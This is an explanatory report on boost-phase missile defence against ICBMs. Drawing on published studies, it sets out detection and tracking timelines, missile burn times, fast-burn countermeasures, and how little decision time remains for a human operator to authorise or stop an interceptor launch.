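# Decision Time in Boost-Phase Missile Defence and Whether Human Operators Can Intervene

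## What is boost-phase missile defence, and what does it mean for a person to be in the loop?

Boost-phase missile defence is the attempt to destroy a ballistic missile while its main engines are still burning, before it can release its warheads. Against an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which has a range above 5,500 kilometres, the defence has about three to five minutes from ignition. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) trace the idea from a 1961 US Air Force programme to the Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s.

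Boost-phase defence matters again because of Golden Dome, the US homeland missile defence programme that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. The plan is to keep interceptors in orbit and begin flight tests in 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). No boost-phase defence against ICBMs is in service today. Orbital interceptors are not yet operational, as Scoles noted in August in *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (2026). The Pentagon aims to finish Golden Dome in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

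### One launch, second by second

Suppose North Korea launches a Hwasong-18, a solid-propellant ICBM, at the United States. In *Golden Dome*, the physicist Frederick Lamb (2026) set out a timetable for stopping this kind of missile. It allows 30 seconds for detection, because analysts usually assume that cloud can hide the heat of the exhaust from warning satellites until the missile has climbed to about seven kilometres. Computing the missile's initial path takes another 15 seconds. The defence therefore has a firing solution, a track good enough to aim an interceptor at a predicted meeting point, 45 seconds after launch.

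Lamb then allows 30 seconds to work out what the rocket is. It could be a short-range missile, an ICBM or a satellite launcher, and an ICBM could be on a test flight. The interceptors launch 75 seconds after the rocket's ignition. They need 45 to 75 seconds to reach the meeting point (their fly-out time), so the collision comes between 120 and 150 seconds after ignition.

The Hwasong-18's engines burn for about 170 seconds, but the missile can reach the nearer American cities without its full burn. By Lamb's figures, it has enough speed to hit Seattle after 158 seconds and Fairbanks, Alaska, after 137. An interceptor with the longest fly-out time would arrive with eight seconds to spare to protect Seattle, but 13 seconds too late to protect Fairbanks.

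This timetable assumes that everything works. It also includes no time for a person to authorise the launch, because the interceptors launch as soon as the identification is finished. If a commander took ten seconds to decide, the eight seconds available for Seattle would be used up.

### The phases of flight

A missile from North Korea takes about 40 minutes to reach Boston. The boost phase is the first part of that flight, from ignition to burnout of the last main stage. It lasts three to five minutes for current ICBMs, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), written by a study group that Lamb chaired. Shorter-range missiles burn for less time, and a 2012 US National Academies study for Congress gave 60 to 300 seconds for ballistic missiles in general.

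After burnout comes the post-boost phase, in which a small manoeuvring stage, the "bus", releases warheads and decoys. This can take minutes, but only a short part of it is useful to a defender. Stein and colleagues cite a review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which took 100 seconds after burnout as the latest time an intercept would still do much good. The review also noted that most missiles make their first release well before then. A missile with a single warhead may have almost no post-boost phase.

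The warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which is the midcourse phase. (Many authors count the post-boost phase as the beginning of midcourse.) The terminal phase starts when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, and lasts less than a minute.

Midcourse is by far the longest of these phases, but the first three minutes offer a way to avoid the problem of decoys. In the vacuum of midcourse, no air slows a light object more than a heavy one, so a foil balloon and a nuclear warhead follow the same path. An attacker can release dozens of balloons, or put the warhead inside one of them. The National Academies favoured midcourse defence but still called picking out the real warhead its most formidable problem. The problem hardly arises during boost, because every warhead and decoy is still attached to one large rocket with a bright plume.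 A single hit can therefore keep all the warheads from reaching their targets, even if those targets are different. The hit may not destroy a warhead, but it cuts off the thrust, so the warhead comes down short, possibly still live.

However, the burn is short and the interceptor has far to travel. Interceptors on land, ships or aircraft have to stay out of range of the attacker's defences, which according to the American Physical Society typically puts them 500 kilometres or more from the point of interception. An interceptor that flies at five kilometres per second covers at most 375 kilometres in the 75 seconds of Lamb's timetable, and less in practice because it needs time to reach that speed. North Korea's geography adds to the difficulty, because a missile bound for the United States heads north over China and an interceptor from the Sea of Japan has to chase it from behind. The American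 Physical Society found no safe position from which a five-kilometre-per-second interceptor could stop a Hwasong-18 launched from northern North Korea towards Boston, even if the defence fired the instant it had a firing solution.

Analysts disagree about how much this rules out. The National Academies concluded that boost-phase defence was impractical for every mission they had examined. Williams and Dahlgren (2022), in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, were more hopeful about one case, in which high-altitude drones carrying fast interceptors wait near North Korea for a slower-burning liquid-fuel missile. But they saw no way, except from orbit, to get close enough to missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China.

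Placing interceptors in orbit solves the problem of geography, since a satellite can pass over any country, but one in low orbit cannot stay there. At any given moment nearly all the interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth, so the defender has to buy enough of them that one is always within reach. Scoles cites an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, the US legislature's budget analysts, that countering ten ICBMs launched almost together would take about 7,800 interceptor satellites.

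### The parts of the system

Every boost-phase defence needs the same few components. Warning satellites use infrared sensors to detect the missile's exhaust plume. Tracking sensors then follow the missile and supply the positions a computer uses to predict its path. The tracking sensors can be on satellites, or they can be radars on aircraft, but Williams and Dahlgren point out that they cannot be on the ground, because the curve of the Earth would block their view for too long. An airborne radar might detect a launch 10 to 15 seconds sooner than a satellite if it is already on patrol within several hundred kilometres.

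A command system collects the tracks, computes the firing solution, displays the situation to the operators on duty and sends orders to the weapons. Existing US missile defences use one called Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes a new long-range radar that feeds its tracks into this system. Golden Dome will have its own command system, and the programme's first large tests concentrated on the software for it and on the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

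The last part of the system is the weapon, which is either an interceptor or a laser. An interceptor is a rocket carrying a "kill vehicle", a small steerable craft that destroys the missile by running into it. The kill vehicle has to find the dim body of the missile beside a very bright plume, while the missile accelerates through about six kilometres per second. A laser beam arrives at once, so there is no fly-out time, but it must stay on the missile for 5 to 20 seconds to disable it. The American Physical Society cites a requirement of about three megawatts for this, with a range of some 300 kilometres against a solid-propellant missile, and reports that present lasers are very far from meeting it.

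Designers can also combine these components, which affects where a person could intervene. In Brilliant Pebbles, a scheme that came out of the Strategic Defense Initiative, each interceptor's satellite carried its own sensor and did not need other satellites to find the target. In such a design, the order to fire need not pass through a control room on the ground unless someone deliberately routes it there.

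### Four acts inside one decision

The decision to fire involves at least four acts, which require different kinds of knowledge.

One is to judge whether the launch is real. The sensors may have malfunctioned, or an adversary may be feeding them a false signal. A few more seconds of data can help a good deal, for example if another satellite detects the same plume.

Another task is to judge whether the launch is hostile. Rockets are often launched for peaceful reasons, and Stein and colleagues warn that a very fast defence could attack space launches or sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments to high altitude and fall back. The rocket's path narrows where it could land but does not establish what the people who launched it intend. Some of the best evidence may come from sources other than the sensors, such as a notice of a planned test or the absence of a crisis.

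Someone then has to authorise fire. More data cannot settle who has the right to take that risk. The American Physical Society notes that a defence against North Korea might send dozens of interceptors over China, and that spent stages and any kill vehicles that missed would come down in China or Russia. If the alarm was false, the United States would have to explain the launches to both countries, which are nuclear powers.

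Finally, the defence must assign a particular interceptor to each target. This is simple for one missile, but when ten are launched in quick succession, with decoy rockets among them and thousands of satellites moving several kilometres every second, no one could do the calculation by hand in time. This is the easiest of the four decisions to leave to a computer, but it still matters because it determines how many interceptors the defence uses and how many it has left for the next missile.

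Published estimates group these acts differently, so comparing them directly can easily mislead. Stein and colleagues use "release time" for everything between the missile's launch and the interceptor's ignition, including detection, threat assessment and assignment. The American Physical Society uses "decision time" for any seconds that the defence allows itself after its first estimate of the trajectory, whether to rule out a false signal, identify the missile or check that its own equipment is working. From here on, this report uses "decision time" to mean the seconds between a firing solution and the last moment at which an interceptor can be fired and still arrive before burnout. This is the upper limit on the time a person has to act.

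### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The standard terms for human control over weapons refer to a loop that runs from sensor to weapon and back. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves the engagement. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself unless a supervising person stops it. In a fully automatic response, often called "out of the loop", the system fires by itself and nobody can stop the engagement in the time available.

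These terms describe authority to fire and leave open who performs the other three acts. In a hypothetical system, an officer's screen shows a confirmed launch 45 seconds after an ignition somewhere in Asia, labels it an ICBM on course for North America and displays a request for approval. The officer approves 15 seconds later, and the software selects an interceptor and fires it. This system has a human in the loop in the full sense of the definition, since no interceptor is fired without the officer's consent. Yet software confirmed the launch, labelled it hostile and matched it to an interceptor. If the label is wrong, the officer will very probably approve the interception anyway, because 15 seconds leave little chance to find out anything that is not on the screen.

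A government might instead give permission months in advance to fire at any ICBM that leaves a certain region, and keep an officer on duty only to judge whether a launch is real. That officer would not authorise anything, but might still be the better safeguard against a false alarm.

Whether a person is "on the loop" or the system is "fully automatic" depends on the missile as well as on the defence. Suppose the imaginary officer has a stop button instead of an approval button and needs 20 seconds to read the screen and react. Against a liquid-fuel missile that burns for nearly five minutes, the system might be able to hold its fire for 30 seconds, which gives the officer time to stop the interceptor's launch. Against a faster-burning missile, it might be able to wait only ten seconds, so the interceptor would leave before the officer could react. Unless the officer can call the interceptor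 back in flight, the system is then fully automatic, even though the officer still has a stop button.

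## How long does a missile burn, and how short could the burn be made?

An officer can use a stop button only if the missile burns for long enough. The burn time of ICBMs now in service depends mainly on the propellant. Solid-fuelled missiles burn for about three minutes and liquid-fuelled ones usually for four to five, though North Korea's largest may burn for nearly seven. Designers could make the burn much shorter, using methods American engineers worked out in the early 1980s.

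### Burn times of existing missiles

Governments seldom publish the burn times of their missiles, so analysts infer them from other evidence. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) uses published data for the stages of the American Minuteman III and, for Russia, Start-1, a satellite launcher with the same stages as the Topol ICBM. The missiles of both countries burn out in about three minutes, and analysts believe that China's solid-fuelled missiles do too.

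The figures for North Korean missiles are rougher. The American Physical Society gives 289 seconds for the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and about 400 for the larger Hwasong-17. The Hwasong-17 figure comes from models based on photographs, and the society's study group thought too little was known about the missile to use it in calculations.

Lamb's timetable depends on a burn time of 170 seconds for the Hwasong-18, which is also a model value. The American Physical Society's *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025) explains that the group based its Hwasong-18 on a generic solid-fuelled missile from an earlier study for the same society, *Boost-Phase Intercept Systems for National Missile Defense* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004). The model fits what is publicly known about the Hwasong-18's performance, but the real burn could be several seconds longer or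 shorter. Barton and colleagues also warn that the burn rate of solid propellant can easily vary by 10 per cent. Ten per cent of 170 seconds is 17 seconds, about twice the margin that Lamb's timetable leaves for protecting Seattle.

Carter's *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984) is a useful source for older missiles and for burnout altitudes. It is a background paper for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. The National Research Council's *U.S. Boost-Phase Defense* (2012), a chapter of the National Academies study, gives only general limits. The table lists these figures, but several rows have no burnout altitude because analysts publish altitudes less often than burn times.

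| Missile | Propellant | Burn time | Burnout altitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 (Soviet Union) | Liquid | About 300 s | 300–400 km | Description in Carter |
| Generic early ICBM | Liquid | 240 s | – | Model by Barton and colleagues |
| ICBMs in general | Liquid | Unlikely to exceed 250 s after detection | – | Judgement of the National Research Council |
| Hwasong-15 (North Korea) | Liquid | 289 s | – | Estimate, American Physical Society |
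| Hwasong-17 (North Korea) | Liquid | About 400 s | – | Estimate from photographs, American Physical Society |
| MX Peacekeeper (United States) | Solid | 170–180 s | About 200 km | Description in Carter |
| Minuteman III and Russian solid-fuelled ICBMs | Solid | About 180 s | About 200 km | Stage data; altitude calculated by Wright for a range of 10,000 km |
| Chinese solid-fuelled ICBMs | Solid | About 180 s | – | Analysts' belief, reported by Wright |
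| Generic early ICBM | Solid | 170 s | – | Model by Barton and colleagues |
| Hwasong-18 (North Korea) | Solid | About 170 s | – | Model, American Physical Society |

The National Research Council's figure of 250 seconds is counted from detection, some time after ignition, so it is consistent with a Hwasong-15 that burns for 289 seconds. It does not fit the estimate for the Hwasong-17, which North Korea first tested a decade after the Council published its figure.

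The same chapter describes boost-phase defence as "extremely sensitive to assumptions about threat booster characteristics", as a recent proposal illustrates. In March 2025 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton presented Brilliant Swarms, a constellation of 1,000 to 2,000 light satellites that would serve as interceptors. Wright reports that the company assumed the boost phase and the release of warheads might together last about five minutes, or seven to eight for a North Korean missile. The longer figure might suit the Hwasong-17. Wright allowed three and a half minutes, arguing that a realistic attacker would use solid fuel, and concluded that satellites as light as Booz Allen's could not do what the company promised.

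The burn times in the table slightly overstate the time available to the defence, since a missile can reach nearer targets without its full burn. By Wright's figures, a solid-fuelled missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres would still fly about 8,000 if it lost thrust four seconds early. The defence would have to stop it about 12 seconds early to make it fall short of Alaska.

### What a shorter burn demands of the missile

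A missile's range depends mainly on its speed at burnout. An ICBM needs roughly seven kilometres per second, whether it takes five minutes to reach that speed or one. A shorter burn therefore means a higher acceleration, and the mean is simply the speed gained divided by the time:

- in 180 seconds, 7,000 ÷ 180 ≈ 39 metres per second squared, or about 4 g
- in 60 seconds, 7,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 117 metres per second squared, or about 12 g

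Here g is the acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 12 g, each part of the missile has to support 12 times the normal weight of everything above it.

Peak acceleration is higher than the mean because a rocket gets lighter as it burns its propellant, while its thrust stays roughly the same. In the American Physical Society's model of the Hwasong-18, the first stage produces 1,160 kilonewtons of thrust. At launch the missile weighs 41.1 tonnes, so this thrust would accelerate it at about 3 g. By the end of the first-stage burn it weighs 12 tonnes, and the same thrust gives nearly 10 g. If a designer cut all the burn times to a third and changed nothing else, the peak would approach 30 g.

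A shorter burn also ends at a lower altitude. A missile that accelerates steadily from rest to seven kilometres per second covers 630 kilometres in 180 seconds but only 210 kilometres in 60 seconds. Most of that distance is horizontal, since the missile tips over as it climbs. If the path keeps the same shape, the burnout altitude falls by two-thirds, from about 200 kilometres to just under 70.

The missile therefore does much more of its accelerating in thick air. The square of its speed after a given distance is proportional to its acceleration (v² = 2ad, where a is the acceleration and d the distance), so tripling the acceleration triples the squared speed at any given point on the path. Drag also triples, because it depends on air density and the square of the speed. The heating rate rises roughly with the cube of the speed, which makes it about five times as high, although the missile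 passes through each layer of air more quickly.

The American Physical Society found a similar effect in small interceptors. Halving the burn time of a five-kilometre-per-second interceptor from 50 seconds to 25 would extend its reach against a Hwasong-15 by only about 15 kilometres, because it would fly faster while still low in the atmosphere.

The motor must also produce three times the thrust to accelerate the same mass three times as hard, so it must burn its propellant three times as fast. This is easier with solid fuel, which burns across its whole exposed surface inside the casing. A designer can enlarge that surface or choose a faster-burning mixture. A liquid-fuelled engine would need pumps that delivered three times the flow.

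Stronger casings, larger nozzles and thicker heat protection all add weight. Each extra kilogram of structure in the last stage reduces the payload by a kilogram. Extra weight in the lower stages reduces it by less, because the missile drops those stages on the way up. A faster burn also offsets part of the payload loss, because a rocket climbing vertically loses nearly ten metres per second of speed to gravity every second, and a fast-burn missile spends less time climbing under power.

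### The studies of 1983 and 1984

President Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles in a televised speech on 23 March 1983. Within four months the aerospace company Martin Marietta had completed a study of ICBMs with short burn times. Carter, a physicist and later US secretary of defence, cited the study in his April 1984 paper for the Office of Technology Assessment.

Carter started with the MX Peacekeeper, whose three stages burn for 55, 55 and 60 seconds and burn out at about 22, 82 and 200 kilometres. The MX's designers had paid no attention to boost-phase defence, and a fairly long burn suited their other aims. Studies for the Defense Department found that a missile of about the same size could burn out in less than a minute, at 80 to 90 kilometres, if it carried 25 per cent less payload. For the MX, which carried ten warheads, that would have meant two or three fewer.

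Burning out so low creates a further problem for the attacker, because at 90 kilometres there is still too much air to release warheads with great accuracy, or to release lightweight decoys at all. Carter estimated that these tasks would take another 10 to 15 seconds, between 90 and 110 kilometres, during which the bus would be exposed. The attacker could reduce the risk by replacing the bus with several "microbuses", each carrying one or two warheads and a simple guidance system. The defence would then have several small targets to hit in those few seconds.

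The paper also described fast-burn versions of Midgetman, a single-warhead ICBM that the United States was then studying and that weighed 15 to 25 per cent as much as the MX. One variant would burn out after 50 seconds at an altitude of 80 kilometres. Making it 10 per cent heavier would let it also carry a substantial load of decoys and other aids for getting past later layers of defence. Carter estimated that these small missiles would cost $10 million to $15 million each for an order of 1,000, two to three times as much per warhead as the MX. The United States cancelled Midgetman in 1992 without deploying it.

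The 25 per cent penalty and the 50-second burn are estimates from design studies, and no flight test has confirmed them. Wright's 2026 statement that an ICBM could burn out in less than a minute still comes from Carter's paper.

### Would an adversary build one?

Carter called fast-burn boosters a "potent, even decisive" countermeasure to almost every kind of boost-phase defence. They would leave interceptors in orbit too little time to travel any useful distance. Lasers would avoid that problem but would have less time to destroy the missiles in a large attack. Carter imagined a defence that needed 160 orbiting laser stations to stop 1,400 Soviet missiles with the burn time of the MX. If the Soviet Union replaced these with fast-burn missiles, each laser would have only 20 to 40 seconds to work, and the United States would need 800 to 1,600 stations.

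Twenty years later, Barton and colleagues similarly described a faster-burning rocket as an attacker's most potent countermeasure.

Supporters of boost-phase defence reply that designing a countermeasure is much easier than deploying one. Wilkening (2004), in *Airborne Boost-Phase Ballistic Missile Defense*, argued that countermeasures to boost-phase defence are harder to devise than countermeasures to midcourse defence. This seems right, since a foil balloon decoy is much simpler than a new ICBM, but it does not show that a determined state would fail. Supporters also object, more specifically, that fast-burn missiles would be expensive, carry less and take a long time to field.

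Carter's figures give only limited support to the argument about expense. All the Midgetman variants had a high cost per warhead, even those without a fast burn, which suggests that much of the cost came from putting a single warhead on each missile. Carter priced 1,400 missiles like Midgetman at $21 billion. To counter them in the laser example, the United States would have had to add between 640 and 1,440 stations. It would have spent less than the Soviet Union only if each station cost less than about $33 million at the lower number, or $15 million at the higher. That is very little for a 20-megawatt laser in orbit with a ten-metre mirror. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the defence, because most Soviet missiles carried several warheads and the replacements would have carried one.

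The loss of payload would matter most to a state with few missiles or with heavy warheads. A state with hundreds of missiles might accept losing a quarter of its payload if it would otherwise lose most of its missiles to interceptors.

Some analysts in the 1980s accepted that the Soviet Union would respond in this way and counted it as a benefit. A missile with ten warheads is a tempting target for a first strike, because one attacking warhead can destroy all ten. If the defence pushed the Soviet Union towards small, single-warhead missiles, both sides would have less reason to strike first. This may be a good argument for arms control, but anyone who makes it concedes that the defence would fail.

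The objection about time is stronger. Barton and colleagues considered interceptors that would accelerate about four times as quickly as an ICBM. They noted that nobody had built one and that it would push the limits of existing technology. A fast-burn ICBM would accelerate about three times as quickly as an ordinary one, while carrying a much heavier payload than an interceptor.

The Kinetic Energy Interceptor, a fast American rocket intended for boost-phase defence, suggests how slow such work can be. According to the National Research Council, development was scheduled to take five and a half years when the programme began in 2002. By the time the United States cancelled it in 2009, the projection had grown to 14 to 16 years and the price of each interceptor had doubled to more than $50 million. But changes of mission and budget cuts contributed to these increases, and an ICBM does not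 need the homing kill vehicle that an interceptor carries.

An attacker might not need a burn as short as one minute. Barton and colleagues judged it practically impossible for any interceptor rocket to reach an ICBM with a boost phase of two minutes or less, even if the missile were launched from a very small country. A two-minute burn requires a mean acceleration of only about 6 g, half that of a one-minute burn and much closer to what present missiles already withstand.

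Barton and colleagues also described a way to shorten the part of the burn that the defence could use, without a radically new motor. The first two stages of a solid-fuelled missile would burn for 50 seconds each instead of 60 to 65. At 100 seconds the missile would split into several parts, each with its own warhead, guidance and small third-stage motor, and each flying to a separate target. This would leave the defence less than 70 seconds to attack the missile as a single object. The attacker would need several guidance systems and would use the space inside the missile less efficiently. Barton and colleagues considered the weight penalty minimal because guidance systems had become so small and light since engineers studied the idea in the mid-1960s.

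Carter observed that experts disagreed less about the calculations than about their implications. Some thought a flaw this serious was reason to stop, while others wanted to continue in case someone found a solution. They also disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would stake its nuclear forces on an exotic design.

No state is publicly known to have built a fast-burn ICBM. More than 40 years after Carter's paper, American and Russian solid-fuelled missiles still burn for about three minutes. This is weak evidence that a shorter burn is impractical, because no country has deployed a boost-phase defence against ICBMs, so no attacker has had to defeat one.

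Russia may already have taken a step in this direction. Wright cites reports that the new Yars-M missile has a separate propulsion unit for each warhead in place of a final stage, partly to complicate missile defence. This resembles the split missile that Barton and colleagues described, but the reports concern how the missile releases its warheads and do not show that its lower stages burn any faster.

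North Korea has shortened its burn times, probably for reasons other than defeating a US boost-phase defence. The estimated burn time fell from 289 seconds for the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, first tested in November 2017, to 170 seconds for the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, first tested in April 2023. Solid-fuelled missiles are also easier to move and hide, and crews can launch them more quickly. According to the American Physical Society, North Korea will probably keep its liquid-fuelled missiles as well, so a defence would face both kinds for some years. If Iran acquires ICBMs, Wright expects them to use solid fuel.

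An adversary has more than eight years to respond before Golden Dome's target date of 2035. Five and a half years passed between North Korea's first tests of the Hwasong-15 and the Hwasong-18. A fast-burn booster would be harder to develop than the Hwasong-18, which followed designs other countries had mastered decades earlier. But Russia and China have far more experience with solid-fuelled missiles than North Korea had, and a two-minute burn would be short enough to cause the defence serious trouble.

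## How long does it take to detect a launch and tell what it is?

The defence loses the first part of any missile's burn time to detecting and tracking it. Lamb's timetable allows 45 seconds from ignition to a firing solution for a solid-fuelled ICBM, and the usual estimate for a liquid-fuelled one is 65 seconds. Barton and colleagues calculated both figures in 2003, and the American Physical Society used them again in 2025. When the defence has a firing solution, it knows roughly where the rocket is heading, but it usually cannot tell what kind of rocket it is or what the people who launched it intend.

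### From ignition to firing solution

The first delay is the wait for the missile to clear the cloud. A satellite 36,000 kilometres up can detect infrared radiation from the hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in the missile's exhaust, but not through thick cloud. Barton and colleagues judged that such cloud seldom extends above seven kilometres. Their model solid-fuelled missile reaches that altitude in 30 seconds, which is also the time Lamb allows. Their liquid-fuelled missile accelerates more slowly and takes 45 seconds.

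On a clear day a satellite might detect the launch sooner, depending on the wavelengths it uses. The satellites of the Defense Support Program (DSP), which have given the United States warning of launches since 1970, observe a band that water vapour absorbs. The vapour hides ground fires and most reflected sunlight, but it also hides the missile until it climbs to about ten kilometres. A newer sensor can use a band that passes through clear air if its software can filter out the extra clutter. Barton and colleagues assumed that engineers would solve that problem. A defender still cannot count on clear skies, because the attacker chooses when to launch.

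"Detection" here means only that one pixel in the satellite's image has become bright. Sunlight on high cloud can also brighten a pixel, as it did in a Soviet false alarm in 1983. Barton and colleagues cite a model in which, against a difficult background of cloud, a pixel covering 1.8 by 1.8 kilometres has a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm on each scan. North Korea would fill about 37,000 such pixels, so a satellite that scanned the country once a second would register three or four false alarms every second. If its operators raised the brightness threshold by a third, the rate would fall to about one every 30 seconds.

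An ICBM's plume can be more than 100 times as bright as either threshold, but even that brightness does not prove that the source is a rocket, because a jet's afterburner also makes a bright spot. A large rocket moves much faster than a jet, and a fire stays where it is, so the software has to follow the spot over repeated scans to tell them apart.

The same scans also track the missile. Barton and colleagues designed a hypothetical satellite using technology they expected to be available within a few years. It would scan the visible face of the Earth in less than a second and locate a plume to within about 300 metres. They estimated that the defence could launch an interceptor once it knew the missile's heading to within seven degrees. This would take another 15 seconds for the solid-fuelled missile, which by then would be 16 kilometres up and 20 kilometres from its launch site. The slower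 liquid-fuelled missile would need 20 seconds.

| Step | Solid-fuelled ICBM | Liquid-fuelled ICBM |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the plume at an altitude of 7 km | 30 s after ignition | 45 s after ignition |
| Software confirms a large rocket and estimates its heading | 15 s more | 20 s more |
| Firing solution, Barton and colleagues and American Physical Society | 45 s | 65 s |
| Firing solution using DSP satellites, Barton and colleagues | 65 s | 80 s |
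| Firing solution, Wilkening | 37 s | 48 s |

All these figures are calculations for model missiles. The American Physical Society based its 2025 figures on the 2003 study and the 2012 National Academies report, so the agreement between the 2003 and 2025 figures is not independent confirmation.

Wilkening assumed nearly the same satellite but accepted a much rougher track. In his analysis, the defence could fire once the missile had moved two pixels across the image, when its heading was known to within about 15 degrees. The interceptor would correct the remaining error in flight. This difference explains most of the gap between the two estimates, which is eight seconds for solid-fuelled missiles and 17 seconds for liquid-fuelled ones. The defence can therefore choose to fire sooner, on a rougher track, if its interceptors carry enough fuel to correct the larger error.

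The data also have to reach the people and computers that control the interceptors. Barton and colleagues did not include processing and transmission delays in their figures of 45 and 65 seconds. Wilkening allowed at least five seconds for tracking, no matter how good the sensor was, partly to cover communications and a local commander's order.

Some details of how warnings travel are public. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, which the command may since have replaced. Sensor reports travel by several routes at once, including a fast one for peacetime and a slower one designed to survive an attack. The receiving centre keeps whichever copy arrives first. If an enemy has already destroyed the fast route, the warning still arrives, but later.

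The instruction also sets different standards for different kinds of warning. For short-range missiles aimed at forces in the field, commanders want the quickest possible reports and accept more false ones. For an attack on the United States, the instruction says "there is little room for error". Boost-phase defence against ICBMs fits neither standard well, because it allows even less time than field commanders have and a mistake could involve another nuclear power.

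One established safeguard is to check the satellite's report with a different type of sensor, usually radar, but in boost-phase defence this check tends to come too late. By Barton and colleagues' figures, a solid-fuelled missile would not rise above the horizon of a radar on land or a ship 1,000 kilometres from the launch site until 87 seconds after ignition. A liquid-fuelled missile would take 106 seconds to rise above the horizon of a radar 800 kilometres away. Both times are more than 40 seconds after the satellites have supplied a firing solution.

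An airborne radar can be faster than satellites if it is close enough. Wilkening calculated that one within 400 kilometres of a North Korean launch site could support an interceptor launch after 29 seconds for a solid-fuelled missile and 35 for a liquid-fuelled one. The radar would also provide a second kind of evidence. But each aircraft could stay on station for only 8 to 12 hours, so the defence would need three or four to keep one in position. Iran is much larger, so the radars would often be too far away, and Wilkening found them slightly slower than satellites there.

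### Why the predicted meeting point moves

In one engagement that Barton and colleagues simulated, the defence fires an interceptor 45 seconds after a solid-fuelled missile's ignition, and the two meet at about 155 seconds. The computer therefore has to predict 110 seconds of powered flight from about 15 seconds of observation. This is much harder than predicting the path of a warhead coasting through space, because gravity almost entirely determines that path.

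Small errors grow quickly over that time. Barton and colleagues estimated that satellite data would leave an uncertainty of about 8 metres per second squared in the missile's acceleration. If that error lasted for the whole 110 seconds, the prediction would be wrong by ½ × 8 × 110² metres, or about 48 kilometres. An error of seven degrees in the heading would shift the predicted meeting point, some 450 kilometres from the launch site, about 55 kilometres to one side. The interceptor can reduce these errors using new data it receives during flight, but its initial direction has to be chosen before those data arrive.

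The missile's acceleration also changes abruptly when it drops a stage, because thrust falls before the next stage takes over. The model missile in this simulation drops stages at about 60 and 120 seconds, both after the interceptor's launch. Tracking software averages recent measurements to smooth out noise, so with a 15-second average it takes roughly 15 seconds to catch up with each change.

The missile may also fly a higher or lower path than expected, or change heading. Solid-fuelled missiles often manoeuvre simply to use up surplus energy, which is how they adjust their range. Wilkening estimated that the predicted meeting point for a missile that does not manoeuvre would be accurate to within a few kilometres, or perhaps a few tens. If an ICBM does manoeuvre, the point can move by several hundred kilometres, even when the defence knows the missile's exact type.

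The interceptor makes part of the correction during its burn, and the kill vehicle makes the rest. In Barton and colleagues' simulation, the kill vehicle cannot start steering until 100 seconds after the missile's ignition, when the kill vehicle has climbed out of the denser air. If the missile did not manoeuvre, the kill vehicle needed to change its velocity by about 0.6 kilometres per second with perfect tracking data, or about 1 kilometre per second with position errors of 500 metres. If the missile tilted by 15 degrees just as the interceptor burned out, the worst moment for the defence, the kill vehicle needed a change of between 1.8 and 2 kilometres per second.

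If the kill vehicle changed its velocity by two kilometres per second all at once, as soon as it could steer, it would be about 110 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been by the time of the collision, nearly a minute later. If it spread the change evenly over the remaining flight, the shift would be about half that. If a manoeuvre moved the meeting point by several hundred kilometres, the kill vehicle could not reach it.

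Barton and colleagues concluded that a kill vehicle needs to be able to change its velocity by 2 to 2.5 kilometres per second, and that more precise sensors would reduce this requirement only slightly. The kill vehicle needs most of that capacity to respond to movements the missile might make later, which nobody can measure in advance.

### What the first minute reveals

Strategic Command's instruction uses "discrimination" to mean separating launches that threaten US interests from those that do not. According to Hayes, discrimination relies on characteristics such as the launch's location and azimuth (the compass direction of flight). The instruction defines a missile threat as a missile that "could potentially threaten" North America, US forces or allies, among others. Because this definition depends on where the missile could go, a test flight towards any of these can meet it as easily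 as an attack.

Even the type of rocket is hard to tell in the first minute. The simplest way to put a satellite into orbit is to launch it on a path much like a ballistic missile's, let it coast to its highest point, and then fire another stage. The United States launched its early Vanguard and Explorer satellites this way, and Barton and colleagues thought a country with a young rocket programme might do the same. The boost phase of such a launch looks like a missile's. Medium-range missiles are also hard to distinguish from ICBMs, since both can accelerate similarly at first.

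If the defence confused these two kinds of missile, it would aim its interceptor at the wrong place, because their burnout points can be several hundred kilometres apart. Wilkening suggested that the defence might have to fire several interceptors to cover both possibilities.

One clue is the launch site, which is known almost at once because the first few measurements locate the rocket fairly closely. A satellite launch is more likely if the site is a known space centre and very unlikely if it is a field of missile silos. The site is good evidence of the type of rocket but weak evidence of intent, because countries also test missiles from operational bases and mobile launchers can fire from almost anywhere.

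The missile's azimuth, or heading, narrows down the possible targets. From North Korea, the headings to major US cities cover about 40 degrees, so a rocket that flies well outside this range is probably not aimed at any of them. Within the range, the heading does little to identify the particular target. At a distance of 10,000 kilometres, an error of seven degrees shifts the estimated impact point by nearly 800 kilometres to either side. The missile could also change course later (a "dog-leg"). The American Physical Society gives the example of an ICBM that starts towards the north-eastern United States and then turns to strike Alaska. A heading towards the United States is stronger evidence of hostile intent than one out to sea, but a country could test a missile in that direction and let it fall short.

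The plume's brightness over time gives more information about the rocket itself. It depends on the thrust and the propellant, and it drops when a stage burns out. It also changes with altitude, peaking at around 30 kilometres, where unburned exhaust gases burn in the surrounding air, then fading sharply before partly recovering. According to Barton and colleagues, the faint period runs from about 80 to 95 seconds after ignition for a solid-fuelled missile and from about 115 to 135 seconds for a liquid-fuelled one.

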